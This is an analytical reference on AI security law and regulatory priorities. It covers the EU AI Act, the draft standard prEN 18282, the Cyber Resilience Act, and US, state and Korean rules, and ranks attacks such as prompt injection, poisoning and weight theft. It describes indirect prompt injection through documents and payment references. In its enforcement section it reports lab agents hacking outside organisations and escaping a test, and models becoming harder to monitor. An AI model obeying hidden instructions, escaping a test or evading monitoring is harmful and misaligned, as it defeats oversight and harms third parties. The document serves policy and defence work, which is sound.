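Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act doesn't mention prompt injection. EU lawmakers took most of its list of attacks from research on classification models, and the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

An indirect injection nevertheless fits the general duty well. Suppose the bank lets a language model read applicants' documents and recommend a credit decision, and an applicant's accountant hides an instruction in a tax statement. The accountant is an unauthorised third party who alters the system's output by exploiting a vulnerability. The list doesn't name indirect injection, but this shouldn't matter because the list begins with "shall include" and so needn't be complete.

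The injection is harder to place on the list itself, because the answer depends on how each attack is defined. The draft standard defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one, which rules out a paragraph of hidden instructions. It defines model evasion more broadly, as any attack that changes correct behaviour on particular inputs, so the tax statement would probably count. The draft also extends data poisoning to data that a system retrieves while running, although Article 15 refers only to training data. Under that definition, the hidden instruction could be poisoning too.

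The standard's drafters defined direct and indirect prompt injection separately and added a section on threats to generative models alongside the sections for the five listed terms. They seem to expect regulators to treat prompt injection as covered by the Act, but a standard can't change what a law means, and a court might disagree.

The provider's duty may not cover jailbreaks and direct injections, because the attacker may be a customer with a right to use the system, who is hardly a third party in the ordinary sense. One could argue that such a customer is authorised to ask for a loan but not to rewrite the model's instructions. If a court rejected that argument, the provider would have to protect the system against strangers who hide text in documents but not against users who type the same text themselves.

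### What the legal terms leave open

In 2024, the law firm Lewis Silkin complained that the EU AI Act did little to explain the attacks it names or to indicate which measures would be appropriate. The firm referred readers to NIST's taxonomy for help, although that is an American document with no legal force in Europe.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the law's vocabulary with that of machine-learning research. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. The Act uses it for resistance to errors, faults and inconsistencies, covered in Article 15(4), and puts deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity" in Article 15(5). A supplier's claim that a model is "robust" could therefore refer to either provision. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against faults but need only "appropriate"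 solutions against attackers, so on a strict reading a bank might have to work harder to prevent mix-ups between customers with the same name than to stop fraud.

It is also unclear how much security a provider can achieve. Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, emphasised that the Act's requirements apply to whole AI systems, while many attacks exploit the model inside. They recommended starting with a security risk assessment and combining established cybersecurity with measures specific to AI, but warned that techniques for securing models have limits. On this reading, a provider whose model nobody knows how to secure can add protection around it, such as the cap on automatic loans. This helps less when the model's judgement is itself the product, because a cap limits the loss on each bad loan but doesn't stop an applicant who fools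 the credit model from getting one.

### Where the duty to test comes from

The duty to test high-risk systems comes from Article 9, since Article 15(5) doesn't mention testing. Article 9 requires a provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system before releasing it. The tests must check that the system meets the technical requirements, including those in Article 15, and the provider must choose its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance.

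Suppose the bank decides that an altered application may fool the credit model at most 1% of the time. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 independent attempts without a success to support that claim at 95% confidence. But Article 9 doesn't require testers to adapt their attacks to the system's defences, so a bank could meet its own threshold using 300 old attacks. The Act also lets providers of credit models check their own compliance, so there may be no outside reviewer to object to the choice of attacks.

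Article 55 is more direct. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. The law presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Developers must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The purpose is to find and reduce large-scale harm. Help Net Security lists chemical and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among such harms. The tests should clearly cover a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, but probably don't need to cover an attack that uses a penny payment to rob one bank's customers.

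The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns Article 55 into commitments. Developers who sign it agree to test whether attackers can get round a model's safeguards and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent outside evaluators. They also set a security goal, close to SL3 on RAND's scale, that covers non-state attackers and insiders. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

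The Code also defines "without undue delay" in days. A signatory sends its first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Article 73 sets similar limits for high-risk systems, with 15 days as the general rule.

The Act also implies a duty to test for jailbreaks. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as ordinary image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), safeguards must take account of foreseeable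 attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification", and must demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider can hardly demonstrate that without trying to jailbreak its own product, so the ban in effect requires testing even for systems that aren't high-risk.

### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the credit model, 16 months later than before, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Parliament and Council cited slow preparation by national authorities and late technical standards, which would have left companies to comply without agreed methods.

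The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for AI inside some products, where existing product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. A manufacturer might then have to look in its industry's product law for rules on poisoned data. The change can't lawfully lower the overall level of protection, but someone will have to judge whether an older law that doesn't mention model poisoning is equivalent.

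### First enforcement

The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

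The office used these powers within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports two sets of formal requests for information. One went to some of the most advanced developers and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, and he describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

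OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' attacks on outside organisations before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By 14 October the EU was investigating both companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

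The doubts come from Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The Act's text only partly supports this reading. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act's definitions treat such testing as a planned exercise, with a document setting out its place, duration and participants, and an accidental escape has no such plan. The Commission's reading has stronger support when the model was already on the market at the time of the test, because the exemption covers only activity before release.

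The Commission has good reasons for its reading. If the exemption covered escapes, a developer would have fewer duties when its agents attacked a stranger during a test than when a customer's agent did the same. But developers could reasonably reply that they need to know before a test which law applies to it. Punto Informatico expects the question to lead to a legal fight.

In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk summarises an open letter from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the office to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They point out that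 the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check. The office's questions so far also rely on what the companies report about themselves.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. If a company sells a bank a credit-scoring program to install on the bank's computers, the program is both a digital product and a high-risk AI system, so the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's AI Act both apply.

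Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act prevents some duplication with the AI Act. The law treats the program as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements and the seller's declaration of conformity shows that it provides the protection Article 15 demands. The seller's risk assessment must still cover poisoning and adversarial examples, and the presumption doesn't cover accuracy or robustness against faults. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's date for stand-alone high-risk systems.

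The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect first, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, and a fuller notice within 72 hours, of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

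For software with an AI model inside, this duty sets much shorter deadlines than anything in the AI Act, and it applies to products that were already on sale. It covers only flaws that attackers have exploited, so a vendor that learned of a flaw like EchoLeak from researchers, with no sign of a real attack, would not have to report it. The final deadline also suits injection flaws poorly, because the 14 days start when a fix is available and these flaws may never have a complete one.

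### Standards that turn the words into checks

The AI Act relies on technical standards to define what "appropriate" means in practice. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. For Article 15(5), prEN 18282 is meant to be that standard.

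The draft went out for comment to national standards bodies on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and its catalogue entry listed 12 January 2027 as the publication date. According to its cover, the draft may change without notice and should not yet be called a European Standard. Following it would be useful preparation, but the bank gets no legal presumption of conformity until the Commission cites a final version.

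A provider using the draft first describes the system's circumstances and the assets that need protection. It then identifies weaknesses, threats and risks, chooses measures and tests them. The section on measures applies each of the five verbs in Article 15(5) to each of the five terms, which makes 25 sets of requirements. The provider tests separately for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model, then runs combined and red-team tests. It must specify what the attacker knows in the adversarial tests, and it needs acceptance criteria. Events in the system's life cycle trigger new tests, because earlier results may no longer apply after an update.

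This would rule out some of the weak tests described earlier, since a bank would at least have to state its threat model. The draft seems weakest on prompt injection. It has about eleven pages of measures for the five older categories and about one page for threats to generative models. Page counts are a crude measure, and other headings may also cover injections, but the balance looks odd given what has happened to AI products since 2025.

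Under the draft, a provider that can't reasonably use a technique may choose another if it justifies this in the technical documentation. The drafters state that their measures don't guarantee protection against all attacks, and they leave ordinary cybersecurity to other standards. Under Recital 76 of the Act (in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*), providers should also take the underlying computer infrastructure into account as appropriate, so a bank would need those other standards as well.

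ETSI, another European standards body, finished sooner. Its EN 304 223 grew out of a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025. Both contain 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. They apply whether or not the system is high-risk, so our bank could use them for its chat assistant. Developers must security-test everything they release, and should use independent testers with relevant skills. Using independent testers is only a recommendation, so a company can claim to follow the standard even if only its own staff do the tests. The standard also requires a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, which a third of the vendors studied by Piao and colleagues lacked. Following the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

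US federal agencies choose their security measures from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by NIST. In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that select and adjust those measures for AI. The planned overlays cover generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. An agency's security staff could then handle an AI agent with procedures they already know, for instance by applying the existing rules on access rights to the agent's tools. Companies outside government may use the overlays but don't have to.

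### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

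These tests measure how well a model can attack computers. The order doesn't require anyone to test how easily an attacker could hijack the model itself.

The order mainly binds the government. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* highlights a directive that CISA issued on 10 June, which changes how civilian agencies decide which software flaws to fix first. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under laws that include the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It contains no exception for good-faith security research, so it is unlikely to reassure researchers who already worry about that Act.

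The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Six companies signed the one-page accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). They agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, as had happened that summer.

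Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and agree with it on what to test, which makes the results hard to compare and means a company could arrange an easy test. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but they face no legal penalty if they break the accord.

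Binding rules for developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and protect unreleased model weights. They must also follow that framework, but the law doesn't require a particular attack test or regular independent audits.

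A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count as critical safety incidents only if they lead to death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the EU's Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

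New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but allows only 72 hours for reporting. A developer working in both states will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline. It will also have to decide quickly whether an event qualifies. OpenAI, for example, had not yet worked out at that stage that its own agents were responsible.

Neither state's law would help our bank much with the penny payments, because the bank is far too small a developer for either law to apply and its customers' losses are far from catastrophic.

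### South Korea

South Korea's AI Framework Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The Act doesn't name particular attacks as Article 15 does, so whether a developer tests for prompt injection depends on its own risk assessment and the ministry's guidance. The government promised at least a year's grace before imposing fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so the ministry's attention probably matters more to a company that can afford to train such a model.

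### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is bound | Is attack testing required? | Deadline for a first incident report | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, by combining Articles 9 and 15 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Yes, by name | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
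| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Security tests, with AI attacks in the risk assessment | 24 hours | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Nobody yet | Yes, in the draft | None | Publication planned for January 2027 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Companies that adopt it | Yes | None | Published December 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers may volunteer | Tests of models' ability to attack, if developers volunteer | None | 2 June 2026 |
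| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | Outside evaluation, method unspecified | None | 29 September 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, mainly large ones | No specific test | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | No specific test | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Developers of the largest models | Risk assessment, with no attacks named | None fixed in the Act | 22 January 2026 |

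## Which attacks matter most to regulators?

The AI Act and the other instruments name many attacks but give little guidance on which to deal with first. A banking supervisor with ten inspectors and 300 banks can't check every system for every attack. If it focuses on the wrong attacks, banks will pay for defences they don't need and may neglect defences they do need.

### Five criteria

A regulator can start by looking for evidence that someone other than a researcher has carried out an attack. This spares companies from defending against attacks that exist only in papers. Such evidence is a weak guide to new attacks, because the first victims may not have noticed them yet.

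How much harm an attack can do depends mostly on what the system does. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) links eleven types of attack to losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but these categories describe the kind of harm, not the amount. A loss of integrity could mean a poor film recommendation or a wrong dose of insulin. Regulators should give most weight to harm to people outside the company, because the company already has a reason to protect its own money.

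An attack requires skill, time, access and money. When it requires less of these, more people can carry it out, and they can keep trying after they fail.

Preventability is whether the regulated company can stop the attack or at least detect it. The Record reports that the UK's NCSC calls prompt injection a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove. Banks therefore could not obey a rule to eliminate it, but they could obey a rule to limit what a hijacked assistant can do.

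The last criterion is whether a test can check that the company has dealt with the attack. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a bank has installed a software update. But nobody can show that a downloaded model has no unknown backdoor, so a rule requiring such proof would mostly produce paperwork.

Regulators can judge how much an attack matters by its documented use, harm and cost. What a rule could achieve depends on whether the attack can be prevented and tested for. When a serious attack is hard to prevent and test for, the regulator may do better to restrict how companies use the system than to demand a defence.

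### The case that attacks on models are overrated

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned whether real attackers would bother with tiny changes to fool neural networks. Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped explain four years earlier why such changes work. Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty papers on defences, nearly all of which assumed that the attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it only slightly. They then searched for a real product that an attacker would need to fool with an undetectable change, and found no compelling example.

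Only some of those papers mentioned a real-world use, and perhaps the most common was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misclassifies it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

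They acknowledged that people deceive models. Spammers put their advertisements into images to get past text filters, and pirates crop a boxing match or film it off a television so that copyright detectors miss it. Viewers of the pirated match can see the changes but don't mind. These attackers need to preserve the content but not its exact appearance. The usual measures of change are poorly suited to such attacks. For example, moving an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change.

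In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued more broadly that attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences designed for machine learning. In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples.

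They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found evasion techniques known for decades. But a page that fooled the system completely would not have gone to the experts, so the sample could have missed the most skilful attackers. The researchers did not settle whether real attackers compute gradients, writing that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

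Two more of their cases concern the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack would seem much easier. The other case is Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. A spammer has to get past all of them, so fooling one model isn't enough.

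*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for network intrusion detection systems, where an outsider can neither see the model's gradients nor send it test queries. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks give too little protection there to justify their drawbacks. However, attackers can evade a model without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the ones that help. For a regulator, it matters whether the malware gets through, regardless of how the attacker found the right changes.

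### What practitioners report

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with AI. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that someone or something had got around an AI system at their organisation. Only five described anything specific to machine learning. Three cases were evasion, but two of those involved self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that these were deliberate. The other two were poisoning. In one, a partner company's employees feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The remaining 19 answers covered data breaches, stolen computing power and other ordinary attacks, or were too vague to classify.

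The survey also shows that people's concern about an attack is a poor measure of its risk. Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack in which a pattern in the training data would delete the finished model. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned about it.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners which parts of their AI systems outsiders could access (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). The table shows how often outsiders had the access each attack requires.

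| Attack | Systems that gave outsiders the necessary access |
|---|---|
| White-box evasion | 4.1% |
| Backdoor through the training data | 4.7% |
| Black-box evasion | 34.6% |
| Model extraction by queries | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | 37.3% |

Access doesn't guarantee that an attack would succeed. Companies tended to allow either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number, while most research papers assumed a number in between. In one survey, 13 of the 16 papers on poisoning made the unrealistic assumption that the attacker controlled 10% to 30% of the training data.

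That last objection is weaker now, because the 2025 study that planted backdoors with 250 documents needed far less than 1% of the data. Attackers may not need to touch a company's own data either, because 48.1% of the practitioners took a model from someone else and trained it further. If that model is already poisoned, the company's control of its own records won't protect it.

Grosse and colleagues argue that the words "where appropriate" in Article 15 are important because systems differ so much in what they expose. They also found no link between practitioners' knowledge of security and how much access their systems allowed. They conclude that companies won't become more secure just by learning more, and that regulation is needed.

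In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) later collected 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and their own research. Many happened because an organisation had not followed standard security and privacy practice. This supports the sceptics, because a regulator would have prevented many of these incidents by enforcing the ordinary rules.

### Have agents changed the picture?

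Nearly all of this evidence predates agents. The 2023 survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Those who think the sceptics are out of date argue that language models have removed the main obstacle to attacks, which was the effort and expertise they took. An attacker can hijack an agent by writing a sentence and putting it where the agent will read it, without needing gradients, a copy of the model or training in statistics.

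The sceptics' own reasoning supports this. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that attackers choose the easiest way to reach their goals. The easiest way to attack a road sign or a phishing filter usually didn't involve a clever attack on the model, but an instruction to the model may well be the easiest way to attack an assistant that reads strangers' messages and can make payments.

Google and Forcepoint searched the web in 2026 and found attempts to hijack agents, but no confirmed victims. Other records are hard to interpret. As of March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but many of these weren't attacks. Piao and colleagues note that the database also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*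 (2025) reports that a keyword search of the same database produced 254 attacks from 2018 to 2024. MITRE's ATLAS, which records attacks on AI in much more detail, had 26 for 2016 to 2024. These two counts differ about tenfold mainly because the collections have different purposes and standards of evidence.

The largest comparison of expert opinion with recorded incidents comes from OWASP, a community of security practitioners that publishes ranked lists of software risks. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both lead OWASP's work on the list, collected 6,639 incidents and had three language models sort them into 20 categories. They compared how often each category occurred with a vote by about 29 practitioners.

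| Risk | Rank by expert vote | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| False memories planted in an agent | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through an agent's tool connections | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |

The two rankings agreed only weakly. Their agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Disclosure of sensitive information was near the top of both. Prompt injection's position in the incident ranking was very uncertain, ranging from 4th to 18th.

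Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low by incidents because companies defend against it, so few attacks succeed. Another possible reason is that about 95% of the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which record flaws in products whether or not an attacker has used them. A flaw that every language model shares may never get an entry, as the disputes over CVE numbers show. The low rank may therefore reflect how people catalogue flaws more than what attackers do.

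There is still little public evidence of losses, but agents have clearly made one kind of attack much cheaper, and attempts are increasing. That justifies rules for agents that can move money or send out private data, but not the same rules for every chatbot.

### Why incident counts mislead

An attack appears in a public count only if somebody notices it and then reports it:

recorded incidents = attacks × share noticed × share of those reported

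Suppose there are 1,000 successful prompt injections and 200 ordinary break-ins in a year. Victims notice 10% of the injections and report 20% of those, which gives 20 recorded incidents. They notice half of the break-ins and report 60% of those, which gives 60. The records would contain three times as many break-ins as injections, although injections were five times as common.

The share of attacks that victims notice and the share they report both vary a lot between types of attack. A bank will eventually notice missing money, but a developer may not notice that someone has copied its model weights, because the original stays in place. A customer may never find out that someone identified their record through membership inference. Whether a victim reports an attack depends on embarrassment, legal duties and whether a suitable form exists. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) argue in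 *Position* that neither ordinary security reports nor general AI safety reports are adequate for describing attacks on AI. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on press coverage, and journalists are more likely to write about a deepfake of a politician than about a poisoned fraud-detection model.

Sorting the reports into categories adds further errors. When Lambros and Wilson checked their classifiers' labels against human judgement, 93% of the labels for prompt injection were right, but only 13% of those for weaknesses in vector stores, which hold the documents that a model searches. They corrected the counts for these errors but could not correct for attacks that nobody reported.

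Expert votes have different weaknesses. Voters are swayed by what they read recently, and they tend to stick close to last year's list. OWASP's 2026 list gives the vote three-quarters of the weight and incidents one quarter, which is reasonable for new threats but makes the result mostly opinion.

Regulators would get better figures by counting attempted attacks as well as successful ones within a fixed group. For example, a supervisor of 300 banks could ask all of them to search a month of payment references for hidden instructions. The supervisor would learn how common the attempts are, including at banks that had never noticed one.

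### The argument for protecting weights and suppliers first

People concerned with national security often rank theft of model weights and corruption of the supply chain as the most serious attacks, because a single successful attack affects everyone downstream. A company can't recall a stolen model, and a backdoor in a widely used model or software package reaches every organisation that builds on it. Agencies have also publicly warned about distillation and prompt injection.

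Which attacks matter most to a regulator depends on how much weight it gives to rare disasters. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of a harmful prompt injection. About 100 companies would then suffer one in an average year. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance per year that someone corrupts the model itself, which would affect all 10,000. That is an average of 10 companies a year, a tenth of the figure for prompt injection, so a consumer regulator might reasonably start with prompt injection. But if the model is corrupted, every company has the same problem at once and may have no safe replacement, and a security agency exists partly to prevent such disasters.

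The argument is strongest for the most capable models. If a model's developer has already published the weights, nobody needs to steal them. If anyone can download a rival model that is nearly as good, a thief gains little from stealing the developer's model, and the theft mainly harms the developer. A thief would gain even less from stealing a bank's small fraud detector.

### A ranking

The table rates seven kinds of attack on the five criteria, for a regulator that supervises many companies using AI and few that develop leading models. The order and ratings are our own judgement. "Data leakage" here means private records appearing in a model's answers without a prompt injection, and "poisoning" includes corrupted models.

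| Order | Attack | Documented use | Possible harm to others | Cost to the attacker | Can the company prevent or detect it? | Can a test check this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary software flaws | Constant | Up to the loss of all data and control | Low for known flaws | Mostly | Yes, for known flaws |
| 2 | Prompt injection | Many attempts, few confirmed victims | Whatever the agent's permissions allow | Very low | It can limit the damage | Yes for the limits, partly for the model |
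| 3 | Data leakage | Many reported flaws, few known thefts | Permanent loss of privacy | Low to moderate | Largely, at some cost in accuracy | Largely |
| 4 | Evasion | Constant, with simple tricks | Usually one case at a time | Low for simple tricks | Partly | Partly, for known tricks |
| 5 | Weight theft | Few public cases | Very large for the most capable models | High | Partly, less so against states | Partly |
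| 6 | Poisoning | Few confirmed cases | Large if many others use the model | Low through the web, high for private data | It can check sources but rarely detects a backdoor | Hardly, for unknown triggers |
| 7 | Model extraction | Large campaigns alleged and disputed | Mainly commercial loss to the developer | Moderate | Partly | Partly |

The top position in the ranking, held by ordinary security flaws, is the most certain. These flaws score high on all five criteria, and both the surveys and the collected incidents support their high ranking. They also make other attacks easier, since someone who breaks into a server may be able to poison the training data or copy the weights.

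Prompt injection ranks second because it is easy to carry out and because of the harm it could cause, not because of known losses. If companies keep giving agents access to payments and the losses still don't appear over the next few years, it should rank lower. Regulators can also write a rule that works against it. A bank can show an inspector that its payment software blocks any new payee the customer hasn't approved, whatever the model outputs.

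Data leakage could easily rank below evasion, which has far more documented use. But companies bear much of the loss from evasion, as when a bank refunds a fraudulent transfer, so they have a strong reason to act without being told to. When a data leak reveals a customer's debts, the customer bears the harm.

Weight theft ranks only fifth because few of these companies hold weights that others would find dangerous. Poisoning ranks low mainly because a regulator can't check for it well. The regulator can at least require records of where data and models came from, which would help companies respond if someone later discovered a backdoor.

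Adding up points would be tidier, but it would treat a cheap attack that causes little harm as equal to an expensive one that causes a disaster. Regulators with different duties should weigh the criteria differently.

### How the order changes between regulators

Ordinary software flaws remain at or near the top for every regulator, so the next table covers only the other six attacks. That table is also this reference's own judgement.

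| Regulator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Evasion | Poisoning | Prompt injection |
| Data protection | Data leakage | Prompt injection | Weight theft |
| Financial supervision | Prompt injection | Evasion | Poisoning |
| National security | Weight theft | Poisoning | Model extraction |

A product-safety regulator would put evasion first, because a single wrong answer can injure someone. In the stop sign example, a vehicle regulator could require a manufacturer to show that its car behaves safely when a sign is missing, covered, defaced or lying on the ground. These tests cover the attacks a vandal could actually carry out, as well as storms and accidents. Tests with carefully calculated stickers would also help, but a car that passed only those would not be safe. A model that reads X-rays is usually less exposed to evasion, because a stranger would first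 have to break into the hospital's network. A medical-device regulator might therefore put poisoning first, especially if the manufacturer regularly retrains the model on images from many hospitals.

A data-protection authority cares whether a system exposes people's records, even if nobody loses money. If it inspected the bank's model for customers who asked for help with debt, it could ask what share of those customers an attacker could identify while wrongly naming at most one in a thousand other people. If the share is high, the bank could retrain the model with differential privacy or without the most sensitive records, or stop showing probabilities. Weight theft comes third for this authority because a stolen model may contain memorised records, and the bank can no longer filter its answers.

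Financial supervisors have to consider many firms failing together. Suppose twenty banks buy the same AI assistant. If the wording in a one-penny payment can make it send money to a stranger, a criminal can use the same wording at all twenty on the same night. A supervisor can see this shared dependence more easily than any single bank can, and it could require each bank to cap automatic payments using software that the model can't influence.

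A regulator should still look at ordinary security first. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites Verizon's annual reports, which recorded 927 confirmed breaches in finance and insurance in the year to October 2024 and 1,300 in the following year. These figures cover breaches of every kind, and perhaps few involved AI. The number that Verizon attributed to large organisations in the sector fell from 117 to 50, so the total is a poor guide to breaches at the biggest banks.

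The attacks that matter most to a national-security agency may start outside the AI model. In 2026, attackers used self-spreading malware to steal some credentials from OpenAI employees' devices. No one has reported that they obtained model weights, but a state could try the same route to steal them, and testing the model's answers would not reveal that danger. The agency would learn more by asking the developer which employees can copy the weights, whether a stolen password is enough to do it, and how much data could leave the network before anyone noticed.
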